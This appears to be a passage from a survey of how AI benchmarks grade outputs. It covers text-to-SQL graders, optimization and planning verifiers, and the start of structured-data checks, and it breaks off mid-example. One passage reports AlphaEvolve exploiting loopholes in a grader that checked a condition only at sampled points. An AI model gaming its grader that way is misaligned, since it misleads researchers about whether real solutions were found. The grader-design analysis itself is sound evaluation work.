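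According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic excluded tasks that showed signs of memorization when it reported the main SWE-bench scores for Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas*, itself a coding benchmark, compares passing patches with the gold patches and finds them too different to have been copied word for word. This comparison can miss the memorization that matters for over-specified tests, because a model may need to have memorized only one function name and can write the rest itself.

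SWE-Bench Pro V2 doesn't remove contamination either, since its public repositories and fixes are older than the models. But when a repaired instruction includes a detail the original left out, a model no longer needs to have memorized it.

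## Grading database queries by text, by results and by equivalence

SQL is the language used to query relational databases, which store data in tables. In text-to-SQL, a model receives a question in ordinary language and writes a SQL query that answers it. Researchers have tried nearly every kind of grader on this task. The best-known benchmarks are Spider, its successor Spider 2.0, and BIRD. Each item has a question, a database and a reference query, and BIRD often adds a hint, such as the definition of a term. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaderboard scores now exceed 80% on BIRD and 90% on Spider 2.0.

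Graders for these benchmarks check a candidate query against a reference query, comparing either the text of the two queries or the results they return. The benchmarks have no hand-written tests like those of a software repository.

### One question, four graders

Suppose a hospital has a table called `tests` with one row per blood test, and every row must contain a patient number. The question is how many patients had a test in 1996. The reference query is:

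```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient) FROM tests WHERE year = 1996
```

The word `DISTINCT` makes the query count each patient once, however many tests they had. A model might write either of these candidates:

```
Nested:  SELECT COUNT(*) FROM
           (SELECT DISTINCT patient FROM tests WHERE year = 1996)

Plain:   SELECT COUNT(patient) FROM tests WHERE year = 1996
```

The nested query lists the different patients and then counts the list, which is correct. The plain query counts tests instead of patients, which is wrong. But the benchmark's database might contain only these rows:

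| patient | year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1996 |
| 2 | 1996 |
| 2 | 1997 |

All three queries return 2, because nobody had two tests in 1996. If patient 1 had a second test that year, the plain query would return 3 and the other two would still return 2.

| Grader | Nested query (correct) | Plain query (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | Fails it, wrongly | Fails it |
| Same clauses, ignoring `DISTINCT` | Fails it, wrongly | Passes it, wrongly |
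| Same result on the database above | Passes it | Passes it, wrongly |
| Same results on several databases, one with a repeated patient | Passes it | Fails it |
| Solver searching all databases of up to two rows | Passes it | Fails it |

### Comparing clauses

*Exact set match*, Spider's official measure in 2020, splits both queries into clauses and compares the contents of each clause as a set, so the order of conditions doesn't matter. Unlike BLEU, the measure gives a yes-or-no score.

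Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, found that it errs in both directions. Its code ignores the condition that links two tables, and the number after `LIMIT`, which sets how many rows to return. Researchers also usually report Spider results with the checks on `DISTINCT` and on constants turned off. On the other hand, it rejects one of these two queries if the other is the reference, although both find the age of the oldest dog:

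```
SELECT MAX(age) FROM dogs
SELECT age FROM dogs ORDER BY age DESC LIMIT 1
```

Exact set match favors models that imitate the benchmark's style. In tests by Ascoli and colleagues, CodeS, a model trained on Spider's examples, beat the ChatGPT-based system C3 by 3.7 percentage points when they compared query results, but by 32.5 points on exact set match. On BIRD, none of five systems scored above 9.1% on exact set match, largely because the grader couldn't parse many of the queries.

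Their own grader, ETM, rewrites both queries into a standard form before comparing them. Some of its rewrite rules apply only if the *schema*, the definition of the database's tables, guarantees a certain fact. For example, `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(dog_id)` are interchangeable only if every dog must have an ID. The nested query for the hospital likewise depends on the schema requiring every test to have a patient number.

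### Comparing results on one database

*Execution accuracy* is the share of questions for which the candidate and the reference return the same result on the benchmark's database. For a candidate *P*, a reference *Q* and a database *D*:

```
EX(P, Q, D) = 1   if P(D) = Q(D)
EX(P, Q, D) = 0   otherwise
```

Benchmarks differ in what they count as the same result. BIRD ignores duplicate rows and the order of rows, so a list of the oldest patients passes even in the wrong order. *UniQL* (2026) compares the order when the query specifies one, and otherwise checks that each row appears the right number of times.

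Comparing results more strictly can't expose an error that the data never trigger. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a real case like the hospital example, in which a query missing a required `DISTINCT` passed because the database had no duplicate values.

Ascoli and colleagues measured false-accept rates for execution accuracy of 10.0% to 23.0% on Spider and 11.1% to 17.9% on BIRD. Under their demanding standard, a query counts as wrong if it relies on a fact that the schema doesn't guarantee, such as no two dogs sharing a name, even if the fact is true of the current data.

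### Databases built to tell queries apart

More databases make accidental agreement less likely, provided that they contain the right cases. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, choose them with the help of near-misses:

1. They make many altered copies of the reference query, each with one change. A change might replace `>=` with `>`, replace 34 with 33, or delete part of the query.
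2. They generate random databases that fit the schema. These include values from the reference query and values close to them, such as 34 and 35, because errors often appear at such boundaries.
3. They keep a database only if it exposes a near-miss that the databases already kept don't expose.

The result is a *distilled test suite*. In the hospital example, deleting `DISTINCT` from the reference produces a near-miss equivalent to the plain query. To expose this near-miss, the suite must include a database in which someone had two tests in 1996.

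For Spider, Zhong and colleagues generated about 94 near-miss queries per question. The original databases failed to expose 5% of them, and using 1,000 random databases per schema reduced that share to under 1%. The finished suites average 42 databases per question. Running all the reference queries on them takes 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

They then regraded the queries from 21 Spider submissions. For a fair comparison, they first repaired the bug that made exact set match ignore the links between tables. The error rates below are shares of all questions:

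| Grader and error | Average | Worst submission |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set match, false rejects | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Exact set match, false accepts | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| One database, false accepts | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| One database, false accepts on the hardest questions | 11.0% | 17.6% |

These rates depend on the suite's verdicts being correct. Two queries that return different results on any valid database are not equivalent, so the suite can be wrong about equivalence only when it passes a query. Zhong and colleagues read 100 queries that the suite had passed and exact set match had failed, and all 100 were equivalent to the reference. With a sample of that size, the true error rate among such queries could still be as high as about 3%.

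The false accepts barely changed the order of the submissions. Kendall's tau between the rankings from one database and from the suite was 0.98, although it fell to 0.82 on the hardest questions.

Random databases can still miss rare cases. One reference query counts the dogs younger than average, and a nearly identical but wrong query also counts dogs of exactly average age. Hardly any dog in a random table has exactly the average age, so the test suite didn't expose the difference. A table with a single dog would expose it, because that dog's age is the average.

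### Searching for a database on which two queries differ

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of SQL queries. Testing two queries on larger and larger databases will eventually expose a difference if there is one, but the search never ends if they are equivalent.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of queries, whether the two are equivalent. A table can hold a step-by-step record of a computer program's run, and a query can check that each step follows from the one before and that the program stops at the end. This query returns a row on some database if and only if the program eventually stops. An algorithm that could decide whether the query is equivalent to one that never returns anything could therefore decide whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do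 this for every program. Formal provers can establish full equivalence only for restricted kinds of queries.

*Bounded equivalence* limits the question to small databases. Two queries are equivalent up to a bound *K* if:

```
Q1(D) = Q2(D)   for every database D that fits the schema
                and has at most K rows in each table
```

*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a grader, SpotIt, that checks this for *K* = 1, then 2, and so on up to 5. There are too many small databases to try one by one, so SpotIt treats every cell as an unknown. It describes the results of both queries as formulas and adds the condition that the results differ. A constraint solver then tries to find values that satisfy all the formulas or prove that there are none. For example, if one query selects rows with `id > 1` and the other selects rows with `id > 2`, the solver finds that the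 results differ for a single row with `id = 2`.

In the hospital example, the plain query and the reference agree on every one-row table. At *K* = 2, the solver can make them differ by giving one patient two tests in 1996. The formulas don't capture every detail of SQL, so SpotIt checks each difference by running both queries on the database it found. These runs confirmed 93% to 96% of the differences on BIRD.

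The check doesn't cover databases larger than the bound. A query for the ten oldest patients and one for the twenty oldest return the same rows from any table of five patients. Klopfenstein and colleagues tried bounds from 1 to 7 rows on one system's queries. They found many more differences at 2 than at 1, but few more beyond 3. This suggests that most differences appear on small tables, although the test couldn't detect any that need more than seven rows.

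SpotIt also keeps a candidate's pass if the solver runs out of time or can't express the query. It could express 94% to 97% of the pairs it checked on BIRD. On Spider 2.0, it could express only 61% for one system and 51% for another, mainly because many queries there use functions that rank or compare neighboring rows.

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten systems' answers to 1,533 BIRD questions. They report that scores fell by 11.3 to 14.2 percentage points, although the scores in their results table imply drops of 10.2 to 14.3. The top-ranked system's score fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, which moved it to fourth place.

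### When the reference is wrong or the question is ambiguous

These drops are weak evidence that BIRD's single database passes many wrong queries, because the reference query is often the one that is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the leading system's queries that SpotIt had rejected. The candidate was wrong in 26% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference was wrong in most of the rest. If the sample is typical, wrong candidates explain only about 3.5 points of that system's 13.5-point drop. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's check but differed from the reference under SpotIt. The reference was wrong in 31 of these cases, and the systems were wrong in two.

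One of the faulty references is meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The codes `-` and `+-` both mean a normal level, so the query should exclude them. It contains this condition:

```
WHERE rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The database treats the text after `OR` as a separate condition that is always false, so the reference query excludes `-` but not `+-`. A candidate that excluded both codes returned the same birthday on BIRD's database, so it passed. SpotIt, the stricter grader, found a database on which the two queries differ and rejected the candidate, even though it was correct.

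This can happen with any grader that defines correctness as matching the reference. A stricter comparison is better at detecting differences between the candidate and the reference, but it can't determine which of the two answers the question.

Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. One BIRD question asks how many male patients with Behçet's disease, examined between 1995 and 1997, didn't stay in the hospital. The reference query counts examinations, while a candidate query uses `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)` to count patients. Both return 2 on BIRD's database. Klopfenstein and colleagues accept both readings, because a hospital might want to know its workload. A stricter reader could call the reference wrong, since the question asks for patients.

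### How many references are wrong

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audits 498 questions from BIRD's Mini-Dev subset and 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow. An agent using OpenAI's o3 model ran SQL to test each reference query and reported possible errors. Two researchers then checked each report independently and looked for similar errors in other questions. The paper also includes errors from an earlier audit of BIRD.

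They found errors in 263 of the BIRD items (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider items (62.8%). The table shows how often each type occurred among the faulty items, some of which had several:

| Error | BIRD | Spider 2.0 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't fit the question | 29% | 49% | Latitude and longitude are in the wrong order |
| Query misreads the data or schema | 58% | 58% | It finds a post's editors instead of its owner |
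| Domain knowledge is wrong | 11% | 12% | "K-12" supposedly means grades 1 to 12, without kindergarten |
| Question is ambiguous | 30% | 24% | Two tables have a column for the diagnosis |

The Spider figure covers only the 121 questions, out of 547, that have public reference queries. The audit used the August 2025 versions of those queries, and Spider's maintainers updated them that October.

Other audits of BIRD have found error rates from 7% to about 50%. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 questions by hand and found errors in 68 (34%). The revised version that BIRD's maintainers released in November 2025 left 47 of the 68 unchanged. The audits use different methods and definitions of an error. Jin and Zhu, for example, count an unclear output format as an error. Experts also disagree about individual questions. Two doctoral students who independently labeled 298 questions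 for Zhou and colleagues agreed on 86%.

### Regrading with corrected references

To measure how errors in the benchmark affect scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that had errors. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 hints, then ran 16 agents on both versions.

Twelve agents' scores improved. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, moving from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to fifth, while GSR fell from fourth to 13th and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th. The rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.32.

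With 100 questions, each answer is worth one percentage point, so agents with similar scores can easily swap ranks. The agents also received clearer questions and hints, so better grading explains only part of the improvement. The best evidence of false rejects comes from 12 questions that CHESS failed with the old reference query and passed when only that query was corrected. On 11 of them, CHESS's original query matched the corrected reference. In five of the 12, the old reference lacked `DISTINCT` inside `COUNT`.

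A wrong reference can also reward a wrong candidate query. When the references were corrected, the agent SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52%. On two questions, it lost credit because its queries left out `DISTINCT`, as the original references had.

Jin and Zhu also added rows to the databases for six questions so that wrong queries would no longer pass by accident. This hardly changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.95 between the rankings before and after the rows were added. Correcting the questions, hints and references mattered much more in this sample, but six questions are too few to show that better databases generally have little effect.

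### Grading against the question

A benchmark can allow for ambiguity by storing several reference queries and accepting a match with any of them, as *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends. For the question about Behçet's disease, it could accept either the number of patients or the number of examinations. But someone has to think of each reasonable reading in advance.

Another way is to ask a model whether the candidate answers the question. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. If the candidate's result differs from the reference's, a model first judges the candidate without seeing the reference query. If it approves, it then sees the reference and looks for reasons to overturn its approval. It can also report then that the reference is wrong or the question is ambiguous. If the results match, only the second stage runs, to catch queries that are right by accident.

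Execution accuracy agreed with experts on 56% of 585 queries, while ROSE agreed with them on 92% with o3 as the judge and 85% with DeepSeek-R1. These figures probably overstate ROSE's accuracy on difficult cases, because Pei and colleagues kept only queries on which two experts had agreed.

The choice of grader makes a large difference for strong models. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on BIRD Mini-Dev by execution accuracy and 88.9% by ROSE. Pei and colleagues examined why the two graders disagreed on four systems. Wrong references accounted for about 45% of the disagreements, and ambiguous questions for about 10%. Some of the rest may come from harmless differences in format, and some from an overly lenient judge.

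Model judges can also be too strict. *The Stochastic Shift* tested a prompt that asks a model to imagine a small database on which the candidate and the reference would differ. SpotIt performs this search with a solver, but with this prompt nothing runs the queries on the imagined database to confirm the difference. The model rejected about 32% of correct queries.

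## Checking feasibility and optimality of plans and optimization answers

A verifier can test a plan, a schedule or a packing list against every constraint, because the candidate is the answer. Showing that no better answer exists is harder, and usually requires a known optimum or a bound on it.

### A knapsack with two best answers

Suppose a bag can carry 10 kilograms, and the task is to pack the most valuable selection of items. There is one of each:

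| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 10 |

The reference answer is A and B, which weigh 10 and are worth 20. C and D also weigh 10 and are worth 20, but a grader that compares text rejects them. A verifier instead works in this order:

1. It parses the answer, and rejects anything it can't read as a list of items.
2. It tests every constraint.
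3. It recomputes the *objective*, the quantity to maximize or minimize, from the answer itself.
4. It compares the result with a known optimum or bound.

```
ITEMS = {"A": (6, 12), "B": (4, 8), "C": (5, 10), "D": (5, 10)}

def grade(answer):
    names = answer.split()
    if any(n not in ITEMS for n in names):
        return "unreadable"
    if len(set(names)) < len(names):
        return "infeasible: repeated item"
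    if sum(ITEMS[n][0] for n in names) > 10:
        return "infeasible: too heavy"
    value = sum(ITEMS[n][1] for n in names)
    return (20 - value) / 20
```

The last line returns the distance from the optimum as a share of 20.

| Answer | Weight | Value | Text match | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 20 | Pass | Optimal |
| C and D | 10 | 20 | Fail, wrongly | Optimal |
| B and C | 9 | 18 | Fail | Feasible, 10% below the optimum |
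| A and C | 11 | 22 | Fail | Infeasible |
| C twice | 10 | 20 | Fail | Infeasible |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Fail | Feasible, 100% below the optimum |

Packing A and C together shows why the constraints come first. Their value exceeds the optimum only because they break the weight limit, so a grader that looked at value alone would rank them above every correct answer. Packing C twice gives the right weight and value, so a verifier whose author forgot the rule about repeated items would accept it. The empty bag, a no-op, passes any grader that checks only feasibility.

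In step 3, the verifier ignores any total the model reports. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes the same precaution in a geometry problem, where the generated program proposes only the centers and the grading code computes the radius that determines the score.

### Measuring the distance from the optimum

The *optimality gap* is the difference between an answer's objective value and the best possible one. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) expresses it as a share of the optimum:

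```
gap = |optimal value − answer's value| / |optimal value|
```

For B and C, the gap is 2/20, or 10%. The formula also gives 10% for the overweight choice of A and C, so the gap is meaningful only for feasible answers. Definitions also vary. In *AlgoWorlds*, Xu, Wang and Meng (2026) use the plain difference, while *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) divides by the answer's own value. If the cheapest delivery route costs 100 and a model's route costs 125, the gap is 25% when divided by the best cost, 25 as a plain difference, and 20% when divided by the cost of the model's route.

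The knapsack's optimum is easy to prove. Every item is worth exactly 2 per kilogram, so no selection of up to 10 kilograms can be worth more than 20. This limit is called a bound, and a feasible answer that reaches it is optimal. Most problems need an exact algorithm, which may contain a bug. Xu and colleagues therefore solved each of their 120 problems with two independently written solvers, and kept a problem only if both found the same unique optimum.

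For large problems, the optimum is often unknown. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, grade 107 tasks from operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like deliveries and staff rosters. A submission that breaks a hard constraint gets no credit. For the others, the validator compares the objective with a reference value *R* and, if available, a bound *B*. When the goal is a low cost, the formula is:

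```
quality = ½ × (1 + (R − cost) / (R − B)),   limited to the range from 0 to 1
```

A submission passes if its quality is above 0.4. If the reference cost is 100 and the bound is 90, a cost of 100 scores 0.5, a cost of 90 scores 1, and any cost below 102 passes. If the bound were 99, only costs below 100.2 would pass. The cost needed to pass therefore depends on how close the bound is to the reference, which may have little to do with how useful the answer is.

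### Simulating a plan action by action

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. Researchers usually describe planning problems in PDDL, a formal language in which each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are true after it. In the standard Blocksworld problems, for example, a hand can put down a block only if it is holding one. Afterwards the block is on the table and the hand is empty.

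A plan validator starts with the initial state and goes through the actions in order. It rejects the plan if an action's preconditions don't hold, and otherwise updates the state. After the last action, it checks whether the final state satisfies the goal. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses an established validator, VAL, to grade language models' plans this way.

In one of their examples, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 produced this plan:

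| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | The hand holds yellow, and nothing is on orange |
| Put down yellow | Yellow is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack red from blue | The hand holds red |
| Put down red | Red is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | The hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | Orange is on red, as required |

The stored plan has only four actions, because red can stay on blue. Exact matching would fail GPT-4's six-action plan, but the validator accepts it. A plan that began by picking up orange would fail immediately, since yellow is on top of it. PlanBench has a separate test that requires a plan to have the lowest possible cost. If every action had the same cost, that test would reject GPT-4's plan but accept any other plan with the same total cost as the stored one.

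Errors can arise before validation, because the grader has to translate the model's sentences into formal actions. Valmeekam and colleagues count a plan as wrong if their software can't extract it.

The early scores are out of date. In *PlanBench*, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the Blocksworld problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash on four PlanBench datasets.

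In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested language models on 360 new and much harder problems and validated every plan with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program, which had 30 minutes per problem. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729 steps. Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans.

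Exact matching causes the same false rejects in scheduling. If two people are free at both 10:00 and 15:00, and the stored answer is 10:00, the grader fails a model that proposes 15:00. Exact matching is safe only if the specification leaves a single right answer, such as by asking for the earliest slot. Even then, it gives a workable but late appointment the same failing grade as a double booking.

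### Checking travel plans

Many everyday constraints have no standard formal description, so benchmark authors have to write their own checks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, did this for trips of three to seven days. An agent receives a request with dates, a budget and sometimes other wishes, searches a fixed database, and writes an itinerary. The grader converts the itinerary into a structured plan and tests two groups of constraints:

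- *Hard constraints* come from the request. They cover the budget, house rules such as "no pets", the type of room, the cuisine and the means of transport.
- *Commonsense constraints* apply to every trip. There are eight, including a sensible route between cities, no missing accommodation, no invented restaurants or flights, and no repeated restaurants or attractions.

Twenty graduate students wrote a reference plan for each request. These plans prove that every request has a feasible answer, but the grader doesn't require a model to reproduce them. Xie and colleagues used the cost of each human plan to set the request's budget, which leaves fewer feasible plans than a generous budget would.

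TravelPlanner reports two pass rates for each group of constraints. The micro pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the plans satisfy, and the macro pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint in the group. If two plans face ten constraints each and one plan breaks a single constraint, the micro rate is 95% but the macro rate is 50%. The main result is the final pass rate, the share of plans that satisfy every constraint in both groups. GPT-4 achieved 0.6% in early 2024.

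Xie and colleagues left the commonsense constraints out of the request to test whether agents would follow them without instructions. That is reasonable for a rule against impossible routes, but a traveler might want to eat at the same restaurant twice, so a check that rejects such a plan is over-specified. *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* (2024) found "odd rules" in the evaluation and explained them to its agents. This avoids false rejects, but the scores aren't comparable with those of agents that had to guess the rules.

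### Feasible answers and optimal answers in recent benchmarks

The strongest models now find feasible answers much more often than optimal ones. In the AlgoWorlds benchmark, an agent uses tools to collect information, such as travel times or vehicle capacities, and then submits one decision. Claude Opus 4.8's decisions were feasible in 96.3% of runs and optimal in 38.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's were feasible in 97.5% and optimal in 38.2%. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a transit route with a shorter travel time than the optimal route but much higher transfer costs, so its total was 63.3% above the optimum.

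Few of these failures come from a lack of information. GPT-5.6 Sol had collected enough to determine the optimum in 89.9% of runs, but 56.3% of those runs still ended with a feasible but suboptimal decision. Models can also rank differently on feasibility and optimality. DeepSeek V4 Pro was feasible more often than GLM 5.2 (83.9% against 64.6%) but optimal less often (16.1% against 24.9%).

Xu and colleagues didn't let the agents run code or use a solver, so the results measure unaided reasoning. Performance also varied widely by problem type, which the averages don't show. Four models found the optimum every time when choosing tickets to cover a set of requirements, but on five of the ten problem types, no model found the optimum in more than 10% of runs.

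Other benchmarks have models write a program that solves many instances of a problem. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CO-Bench*, collected 36 such problems, including aircraft landing and crew scheduling. An infeasible answer, an error or a timeout scores 0. A feasible answer scores the ratio of its objective value to the best known one, with the smaller number on top. The best agents used OpenAI's o3-mini and improved their programs over up to 64 attempts:

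| | Average score | Problems with valid answers on every instance | Instances within 1% of the best known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini with evolutionary search | 0.84 | 50.0% | 42.6% |
| o3-mini with repeated refinement | 0.84 | 55.6% | 44.8% |
| Human experts with 30 minutes per problem | 0.80 | 61.1% | 39.4% |

The agents have the higher average score, but the experts' programs are more dependable. For someone who needs a valid crew schedule every day, the middle column matters most. The scoring formula also penalizes answers that are better than the best known value, because the ratio falls below 1 again. Sun and colleagues report that agents surpassed the best known solutions on three problems.

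*HeuriGym* (2025) avoids that penalty by capping the ratio at 1. It uses separate programs to check the constraints and to compute the cost, and combines their results in one index:

```
yield   = feasible instances / all instances
quality = average of min(1, expert's cost / model's cost) over the feasible instances
index   = 2 × quality × yield / (quality + yield)
```

Within ten rounds of feedback, o4-mini's programs produced output in the right format for all 218 instances, but satisfied the constraints on only 74.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best index, 0.62. A model with expert-level answers to 45% of the instances and no feasible answer to the rest would also score 0.62, so the index doesn't support *HeuriGym*'s description of Gemini's solutions as about 60% as effective as the experts'.

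In ORAgentBench, agents must extract the rules of a task from several files. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, passed 35.5% of the tasks. On medium-difficulty tasks, its average feasibility score was 0.68, but its pass rate was 39%. Li and colleagues attribute 54.8% of all failed runs to modeling errors, such as missing a rule or encoding it wrongly.

Some problems have no feasible answer, and a model should recognize this. Confirming that none exists takes a proof or an exhaustive search, so the benchmark's author has to do this in advance. Direct answers can be infeasible even on instances known to be solvable. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* reports that, on the problem of fitting one network inside another, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave a feasible answer to 31.2% of the solvable instances.

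### Grading a formulation by its final value

Companies often solve planning problems with a solver, a program that finds the best solution to a mathematical formulation. In *optimization modeling*, a language model translates a problem described in words into a formulation, which consists of variables, an objective and constraints. A solver such as Gurobi then computes the optimal value. Most benchmarks use *objective-value matching*, which passes the formulation if this value matches a stored one, without examining the formulation itself.

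A formulation of the knapsack problem uses one variable per item for the number packed:

```
maximize    12a + 8b + 10c + 10d
subject to   6a + 4b +  5c +  5d ≤ 10

correct:    a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1
wrong:      a, b, c and d are each 0, 1, 2, 3, ...
```

The wrong version permits any number of each item, but at a capacity of 10 its optimal value is still 20, so it passes. Inspecting the packed items might not expose the error either, because the solver could return A and B. At a capacity of 12, the correct optimum is 22, while the wrong version packs A twice and reaches 24.

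An extra constraint can go unnoticed in the same way. In an example from *ORGEval* (2025), a factory makes cars, and a wrong formulation limits the total to 40. With a production capacity of 80, the correct plan is to make 40 SUVs for $2,000, so both formulations give the same answer. With a capacity of 200, the correct plan is 100 SUVs for $5,000, but the wrong formulation still allows only 40 cars. Trying several sets of data would expose such errors, just as several databases expose wrong queries. *OptArgus* (2026) adds that solver code can omit a whole group of constraints and still return the right value if those constraints don't affect the optimum for the given data.

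Objective-value matching also causes false rejects. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) points out that stating profits in another currency changes the optimal value but not the best plan. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) allows for another common difference by passing a formulation if its optimum matches with either whole-number or fractional variables. This helps when the problem doesn't say which to use, but it can also pass an unusable plan, such as one that sends out half a truck.

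*SemOPT* (2026) uses two measures to bound the true success rate. Matching the objective value gives an upper limit, because some wrong formulations pass. Requiring the formulation to match a reference exactly gives a lower limit, because a correct formulation may be written differently.

When a solver reports success, that is weaker evidence of a correct answer than a value that matches the reference answer. Gurobi reports OPTIMAL when it has solved the formulation it received, but that formulation may not describe the problem. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) ran 11 models on 561 tasks. Of the 4,602 programs that reported OPTIMAL, 338 (7.3%) returned a wrong value. Claude Opus 4.6 had more OPTIMAL results than GPT-5.5 (478 against 470) but fewer correct values (442 against 447).

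### Wrong answers in the optimization datasets

Many of the stored values are wrong. *Solver-Informed RL* (May 2025) mentions "minor errors" in the usual test sets. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (August 2025) reported error rates of at least 26.4% for NL4Opt, a set of simple problems, and at least 54% for IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems.

For *OptiMind* (2025), professors and doctoral students spent a month checking the datasets, going over each one four times. They found errors in 50% of the test problems in IndustryOR and 41% of those in OptMATH. Some problems lacked necessary data or had no feasible solution. Others were ambiguous, didn't specify whether quantities had to be whole numbers, or had a wrong stored answer.

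*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) concludes that the published success rates are optimistic upper bounds, but the error rates alone don't establish this. A wrong stored value, like a wrong reference query, can fail a correct answer as well as pass a wrong one. The survey lists 57% as the best result on IndustryOR. If that result came from the version with at least 54 flawed problems, the system must have passed at least 11 of them.

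### Rounding errors and exact arithmetic

The knapsack checker is exact because it uses only whole numbers. With decimals, rounding can push a total slightly over the limit, so graders allow a small tolerance, as the output checkers in programming contests do. For objective values, *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) uses an absolute tolerance of 10⁻² and a relative one of 10⁻⁴. The relative tolerance amounts to $100 on a cost of $1 million.

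A tolerance can make a checker accept invalid answers, especially when a system searches for the highest possible score. For example, two circles of radius 1 fit side by side in a strip 4 units wide. If the checker permits an overlap of 10⁻⁶, it also accepts a radius of 1.00000025. This error is harmless in a delivery schedule, but in mathematics the larger radius could be mistaken for a new record.

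Two kinds of arithmetic avoid this problem:

- *Rational arithmetic* stores numbers as fractions of whole numbers. The sum of 1/10 and 2/10 is then exactly 3/10.
- *Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. To check that √2 + √3 is at most 3.15, a program can start with the ranges 1.41 to 1.42 and 1.73 to 1.74. The sum is between 3.14 and 3.16, which settles nothing. With one more decimal place, the sum is between 3.146 and 3.148, which proves the claim.

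A check that uses interval arithmetic doesn't accept a false claim if the program rounds every range outward, but it can fail to confirm a true one because the ranges tend to be wider than necessary. *Effective alpha theory certification using interval arithmetic* (2024), which certifies solutions of systems of equations, compares its interval results with exact ones and describes the intervals as conservative.

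Exact arithmetic is slow, but only the final answer needs it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score well. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies it to the exponent ω, which describes how the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size. The search for a smaller upper bound on ω uses floating-point numbers. A separate program then rounds the solution to fractions and recomputes everything exactly. Since logarithms are rarely fractions, it replaces each one with a fraction that is slightly too high or too low, in whichever direction can't make a false bound pass.

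More precise arithmetic doesn't help if the grader checks the wrong condition. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the grading instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was that the grader checked only separate points when a condition, such as a function being positive, had to hold everywhere.

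Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the grader tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function *x*(*x* − 0.1) is zero at the first two points and positive at the rest, so it passes, but it equals −0.0025 at 0.05. Computing the eleven values with exact fractions wouldn't expose the error. Interval arithmetic can, if the program evaluates the function over the whole intervals between the points, because it then covers every value of *x*.

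A similar gap appears when a construction must work for infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve search for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite spaces whose size depends on a prime number. The grader could try many primes but not all. In three dimensions, another AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the sets' size and a proof. The researchers compared such formulas with the computed sizes for several primes and, in one case, also used a third system, AlphaProof, to turn the proof into one that a computer can check. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

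## Checking structured data, function calls and final states

The knapsack verifier can compute the value of a packing list from the items on it, but a grader can't compute the right values for a record copied from a document from the record alone, because those values are in the document. The grader needs either a reference record or a rule that connects the fields.

### One invoice, two records

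Suppose an invoice dated March 4, 2026 charges 12.50 for paper and 30.00 for ink, 42.50 in total. A model has to turn it into JSON, a text format that pairs the name of each field with a value. The specification names the fields but doesn't prescribe a date format. The reference answer is:

```
{"date": "2026-03-04",
 "items": [{"name": "paper", "price": 12.50},
           {"name": "ink",   "price": 30.00}],
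 "total": 42.50}
```

One candidate is a rearranged version with the same content:

```
{"total": 42.5,
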